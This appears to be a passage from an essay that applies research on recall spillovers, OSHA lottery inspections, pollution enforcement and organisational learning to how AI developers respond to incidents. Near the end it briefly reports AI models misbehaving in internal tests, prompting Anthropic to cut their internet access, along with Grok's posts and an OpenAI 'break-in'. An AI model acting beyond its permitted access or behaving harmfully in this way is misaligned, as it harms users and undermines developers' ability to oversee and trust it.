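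Sales of infant and preschool toys also fell about 25% from earlier years at manufacturers with no recalls, and toy companies' share prices showed a similar effect across the industry. Parents seem to have avoided a type of toy more than a particular company. A manufacturer in that position has little commercial reason to check the rest of its own range first, but good reason to want the whole industry to improve.

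Mackalski and Belisle, in *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall on a brand*, found a different pattern from the toy recalls when they examined Land O'Lakes' 2003 butter recall. Sales fell for other products in the same brand family and for supermarkets' own brands, but not for competing brands, and the effect faded quickly. One possible reason for the difference is that Land O'Lakes put its name on all its products, whereas parents may not have known or cared who made a particular toy. Brand had some effect for toys too, but a recall could either raise or lower sales of the brand's other toys, depending on the toys.

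AI models are probably more like the butter, because many people know that ChatGPT and Sora came from the same company, and a business customer that buys several services from one developer certainly knows who makes them. But if the damage fades within weeks, it may be gone before the developer finishes reviewing its other models.

The car study found that, for the same large rise in recalls, makes with a poorer reputation went on to have 0.77 fewer problems per 100 cars, while makes with a better reputation had 0.32 fewer. Kalaignanam and colleagues think that a good reputation protects a make from its customers' anger and so weakens its motive to improve. A simpler explanation is that worse makes had more faults left to fix, and the study can't fully separate the two. If reputation is the reason, an AI developer known for safety may also have less motive to improve after a failure.

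Investors can punish a company more severely than customers do. Ball and colleagues report that Jarrell and Peltzman's 1985 study of car and drug recalls found that shareholders lost more than the firm spent on repairing or replacing the product. Managers who care about the share price therefore have a reason to prevent another recall of any of the firm's products. But a falling share price does not show that they then spent more on safety, and they could also respond by cutting costs.

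Ball and colleagues also cite work by Haunschild and Rhee on car makers, which found that recalls had more influence on later recalls when the firm had started them voluntarily. If that applies to AI, a developer that reviews its other models because a regulator told it to may learn less than one that chose to, even if both run the same tests.

### When everyone can see the failures

More recent research examines what happens when failures that a firm had kept from the public are revealed all at once. For 20 years, the FDA let some manufacturers report device problems in summaries that it did not publish. In June 2019, after a news investigation, the FDA ended the arrangement and released about six million reports covering 102 types of device.

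Cunningham and Kao (2025), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, compared these types of device with others before and after the release. Applications for new devices fell by 19% in the exposed markets, mostly because firms learned about their competitors' problems. The disclosure of their own problems seems to have mattered less.

Applications also fell in markets that were technologically related but had no hidden reports. Technological links are a better measure of relatedness than the FDA's specialties, because a firm applying to sell a new device usually has to name a similar earlier device, and the regulator checks the claim. By contrast, Galasso and Luo, in a 2026 journal article, found no effect of lawsuits on neighbouring categories. A lawsuit mostly concerns one defendant's product, whereas every engineer in the field can learn from six million reports which technologies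 tend to fail, so it makes sense that the reports would have a wider effect.

The firms' responses were not all good for safety. Newcomers to the exposed markets introduced devices that were more novel, safer and of higher quality. But after a failure in one product, companies already in those markets moved research to their other products, apparently because those were in markets under less scrutiny. An AI developer could similarly shift effort from a closely regulated chatbot to a product that the regulator can't investigate. Ofcom found that it couldn't investigate the standalone version of Grok.

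Drug companies seem to react in the opposite way from device firms. Galasso and Luo report that Krieger and colleagues (2022) found that firms had more projects in development after withdrawing a drug, while their rivals had fewer. The contrast may arise partly because the drug study counted projects in development, whereas the device study counted only finished products. A firm that loses a drug needs a replacement and may start several projects, but none of them will reach a regulator for years.

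The rivals' behaviour probably depends on what they can learn from the failure. When a firm recalls a familiar type of device, competitors can assume that the firm made a mistake and that the type still works. A drug withdrawal, by contrast, may mean that every drug of that kind is dangerous. AI incidents can be read both ways, and Anthropic took OpenAI's break-in as a possible warning about its own models.

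## Workplace inspections and their effect on sister sites

Recalls don't happen at random, so it is hard to tell whether they cause the changes that follow them. Workplace safety inspections in the United States avoid this problem, because for years the government chose some sites by lottery.

In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (2017), Johnson, Levine and Toffel used that lottery to test whether inspecting one site reduces injuries at the company's other sites. They wrote the study for the US Labor Department, whose Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carries out the inspections.

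### How the lottery worked

Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. The roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates went on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office couldn't inspect every site on its primary list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. Offices that finished the primary list did the same with the secondary one. The study uses the lists from 2001 to 2010.

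OSHA normally sends many of its inspectors to places with recent injuries or complaints. A company with a poor safety culture has injuries at many sites, so its uninspected sites would have high injury rates even if inspections helped. Conversely, if a troubled company had already brought in new managers, injuries might fall at all its sites and the inspection would get the credit. Choosing sites by lottery guards against both errors, because a troubled company is no more likely than any other to be selected.

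However, a company with many dangerous sites has more tickets in the lottery. The researchers therefore worked out how many of a site's siblings OSHA could be expected to pick. Suppose a site has two siblings on the lists, one under an office that picks 25% of its list and one under an office that picks 75%:

0.25 + 0.75 = 1 expected pick

If the software picks both siblings, the number picked is one more than expected, and if it picks neither, the number is one fewer. The study compares sites with the same expected number of picks, so the remaining differences come from luck.

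OSHA did not inspect every site it picked. Each extra pick led to 0.57 extra inspections on average and lowered the injury rate at sibling sites by 0.029, so each extra inspection lowered it by about 0.029 / 0.57 = 0.05. This assumes that being picked affected a company only through the inspection, which is plausible because OSHA didn't tell sites that the software had picked them.

### Which siblings improved

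The study counts injuries that kept someone off work, per 100 full-time workers a year. Across 35,461 sites at 8,851 companies, the average was 2.3. One more inspection at a sibling site in the previous four years lowered the rate by 0.05, or 2.2%.

If inspections had no effect on sister sites, chance would produce a result this large only about 1% of the time (p = 0.011). The size of the effect is much less certain. The standard error of 0.020 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 3.9%, so the true effect could be very small.

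The researchers repeated the analysis for sister sites that were closer together or in the same industry. The table shows how much one extra inspection lowered the injury rate.

| Where the inspected sibling was | Any industry | Same industry |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the country | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| Same OSHA region (one of about ten) | 0.175 | 0.135 (not significant) |
| Same local OSHA office | 0.289 (not significant) | 0.201 (not significant) |

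The fall was 7.7% for sister sites in the same region and 12.5% for those under the same local office, though the second figure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Nearby sites may share a regional manager, or their managers may expect a visit from the same inspectors.

The evidence for an effect on distant siblings is weaker than the national average suggests. Only about a fifth of the sibling inspections took place in the same region. If each of those lowered the rate by 0.175 and inspections elsewhere did nothing, the national average would still be about 0.03, well within the margin of error around the estimate of 0.05. The whole effect could therefore have been regional.

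The researchers expected a stronger effect within the same industry, partly because of Szulanski's work on why practices are hard to transfer. They found no sign of one. That would be good news for AI developers with very different products, but the test could not distinguish the two effects well. Roughly 70% of the inspected siblings were in the same industry, so the two columns mostly cover the same inspections.

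All of these figures rely on companies' own injury reports. An inspection could lead a company's other sites to report fewer of their injuries, or to keep better records, which would hide some of the improvement.

### Neighbouring companies

The researchers also looked for an effect on other workplaces nearby, whoever owned them. They defined neighbours in four ways, combining either the same local labour market or the same zip code with either a broad or a narrow definition of industry. The estimated falls in injury rates ranged from 0.072 to 0.125 per inspection, but none was close to statistically significant.

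Johnson and colleagues' estimates don't really support their conclusion that any effect across companies is probably much smaller than the effect within them. All four estimates across companies are smaller than the 0.175 for siblings in the same region, but larger than the 0.05 for siblings across the country. A safer conclusion is that the study could not measure the effect on neighbours.

Ordinary inspections may also attract too little attention to change other companies. In separate work, Johnson found that OSHA's press releases about severe violations improved compliance at other nearby workplaces in the same industry. One press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections did, according to Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy.

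### A company with ten sites

Imagine a company with ten sites, each with 200 full-time workers. OSHA inspects one of them. The other nine have 1,800 workers, who at the average rate suffer about 41 serious injuries a year, or 166 over four years. The inspection lowers that total by:

0.05 × 18 × 4 = 3.6 injuries

The confidence interval is about 0.8 to 6.4 injuries. Nobody at the company would notice a change this small, because injuries vary far more than that from year to year.

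The total benefit at sibling sites is still large compared with the benefit at the inspected site. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries at the inspected site over five years, a fall of 9%. The percentage fall at each sibling is only about a quarter as large, but there are nine siblings. With two siblings of the same size, the total would be 0.8 injuries. The calculation also assumes that an inspection helps each sibling equally, however many sites the company has, which seems doubtful for the largest companies.

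### How solid is the direct effect?

If inspections did little for the inspected site, a benefit at its siblings would be hard to believe. Estimates of the direct effect vary a good deal:

- Arnold Ventures, a funder of the research, gives a more cautious reading based on the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. Inspected sites had 4% fewer serious injuries, or 0.8 per inspection, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). This is a conservative figure, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the comparison sites within the next three years.
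- An earlier study of random inspections in California found a 9.4% fall in injuries and a 26% fall in their cost, as Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) recall in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*.
- Singleton and Li (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same OSHA programme independently and found a fall of about 20%. They used a broader measure that includes injuries after which a worker changed jobs or did restricted work.

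The direct effect is probably real, but if it is only 4%, a 2.2% effect on sister sites looks surprisingly large. The sister-site result comes from one report. An earlier draft used a different statistical model and had broadly similar results, but there seems to be no journal version or independent replication.

### Fear of being next

After an inspection at one site, a company might improve its other sites because it learned something useful from the inspector or because it expects more inspections. OSHA's rules strengthen the second motive. After OSHA cites one site, it can treat the same fault at another of the company's sites within three years as a "repeat" violation. From 2003, a sufficiently serious violation at one site also gave the company's other sites higher priority for inspection. Some sister sites may therefore have improved because OSHA inspected them too.

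The 2023 paper contains some evidence against fear as the explanation. In its appendix, Johnson and colleagues compared sites just above and just below the injury-rate cutoffs for OSHA's lists. Being just above a cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points. But among sites that OSHA did not pick, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year than those below it.

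This doesn't settle the question, because nobody at the sites knew they were on a list until an inspector arrived, whereas a company that has just had one site inspected knows that more inspections could follow.

Pollution control in Texas suggests that the threat of inspections can do much to deter violations. The state scores each plant on its own record and each company on the records of all its plants, so a violation at one plant can bring inspectors to the others. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, modeled this system using records from 7,379 plants and simulated different ways of targeting extra inspections. For companies with several plants, targeting by company score in the simulations reduced the estimated social cost of pollution by 76.2% compared with untargeted inspections, while targeting by each plant's own score reduced it by 55.3%.

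Of the 76.2%, 8.7 percentage points came from helping inspectors find bad plants, and the other 67.5 came from giving owners a reason to behave better at all their plants. These results come from simulations and depend on the regulator sticking to its policy, but they suggest that a regulator who wants a company to fix its other products should make the first failure count against all of them. The American state laws on frontier AI don't require rechecking a developer's other models, so they create little pressure of this kind.

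Pressure on one site can also make its sister sites worse. Rijal and Khanna (2017), in *High Priority Violations and Intra-firm Pollution Substitution*, studied 24,048 American facilities covered by air pollution rules. When one plant was in serious violation, compliant plants of the same company and industry increased their emissions by about 43% according to the draft's abstract, or 35% according to its introduction. The company probably moved some of its pollution to these plants because regulators required the violating plant to cut its emissions. The study matched similar plants rather than assigning them at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the increase.

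### Pizza shops with the same owner

The OSHA study shows that a company's sites can affect one another, but not what passes between them. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) looked more directly at learning, using a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza shops in south-western Pennsylvania. All the shops were franchises of the same corporation but had ten different owners.

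As a shop made more pizzas, its cost per pizza fell. Shops also benefited from the experience of other shops with the same owner, but not from that of shops with different owners. Sharing a brand was evidently not enough to spread what people had learned. Owners could pass on a good method or move staff between their shops, and they had little reason to help a rival franchisee.

The shops also quickly lost what they had learned. This is a reason for an AI developer to write a lesson into a release check instead of relying on the people who remember the incident. But the pizza makers learned from everyday work and could see their costs every week. A safety team may wait months for the next incident, and the absence of one doesn't show that the team has learned anything.

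Ownership was not randomly assigned. If an owner's shops were also close together or served similar customers, that could explain some of the apparent learning.

### Deaths spread across surgeons

How widely a company applies a lesson may also depend on who seems to be at fault. Desai (2015), in *Learning through the Distribution of Failures within an Organization*, studied deaths after heart bypass surgery in California hospitals from 2003 to 2010. He predicted that a hospital would learn less if its deaths were concentrated among a few surgeons, because managers would blame those surgeons and not look for other causes.

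Across more than 115 hospitals, death rates improved most where the deaths were spread across several surgeons, according to CU Denver Business School's *Study by Associate Professor of Management Vinit Desai Published in Foremost Management* (2015). Those hospitals tended to change their procedures, while more surgeons tended to leave hospitals where the deaths were concentrated.

Alternatively, deaths spread across many surgeons may be a sign of a faulty procedure, which a hospital can correct for everyone at once. If one surgeon is much worse than the others, replacing that surgeon may be the right response, and there may be little for the rest to learn.

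An incident in a single AI model looks like a concentrated failure, even if the cause is a training environment that several models share. xAI blamed one employee for Grok's posts in May 2025, whereas Anthropic had found misbehaviour in several models before it cut off internet access for all its internal tests. Two cases are weak evidence, but Desai's results suggest that developers should search the records of their other models before deciding who or what was to blame.

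### From inspections to AI incidents

An inspection is much milder than an accident. The inspector walks through the site, points out hazards and may recommend a fine, usually when no one has just been hurt. After a serious accident, managers may be more willing to change, but also more distracted. Johnson and colleagues say their results cannot be applied even to OSHA inspections that follow an accident or complaint.

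The inspected workplaces were also more alike than many AI products. More than half of the sites in the lottery were factories, and a missing machine guard is dangerous in any of them. A chatbot and a video generator may not share any comparable fault.

A lottery of safety audits could in principle test for spillover among AI developers too. But the OSHA study needed 8,851 companies to detect a 2.2% change. There are only a few large AI developers, so a lottery could detect only a very large effect.
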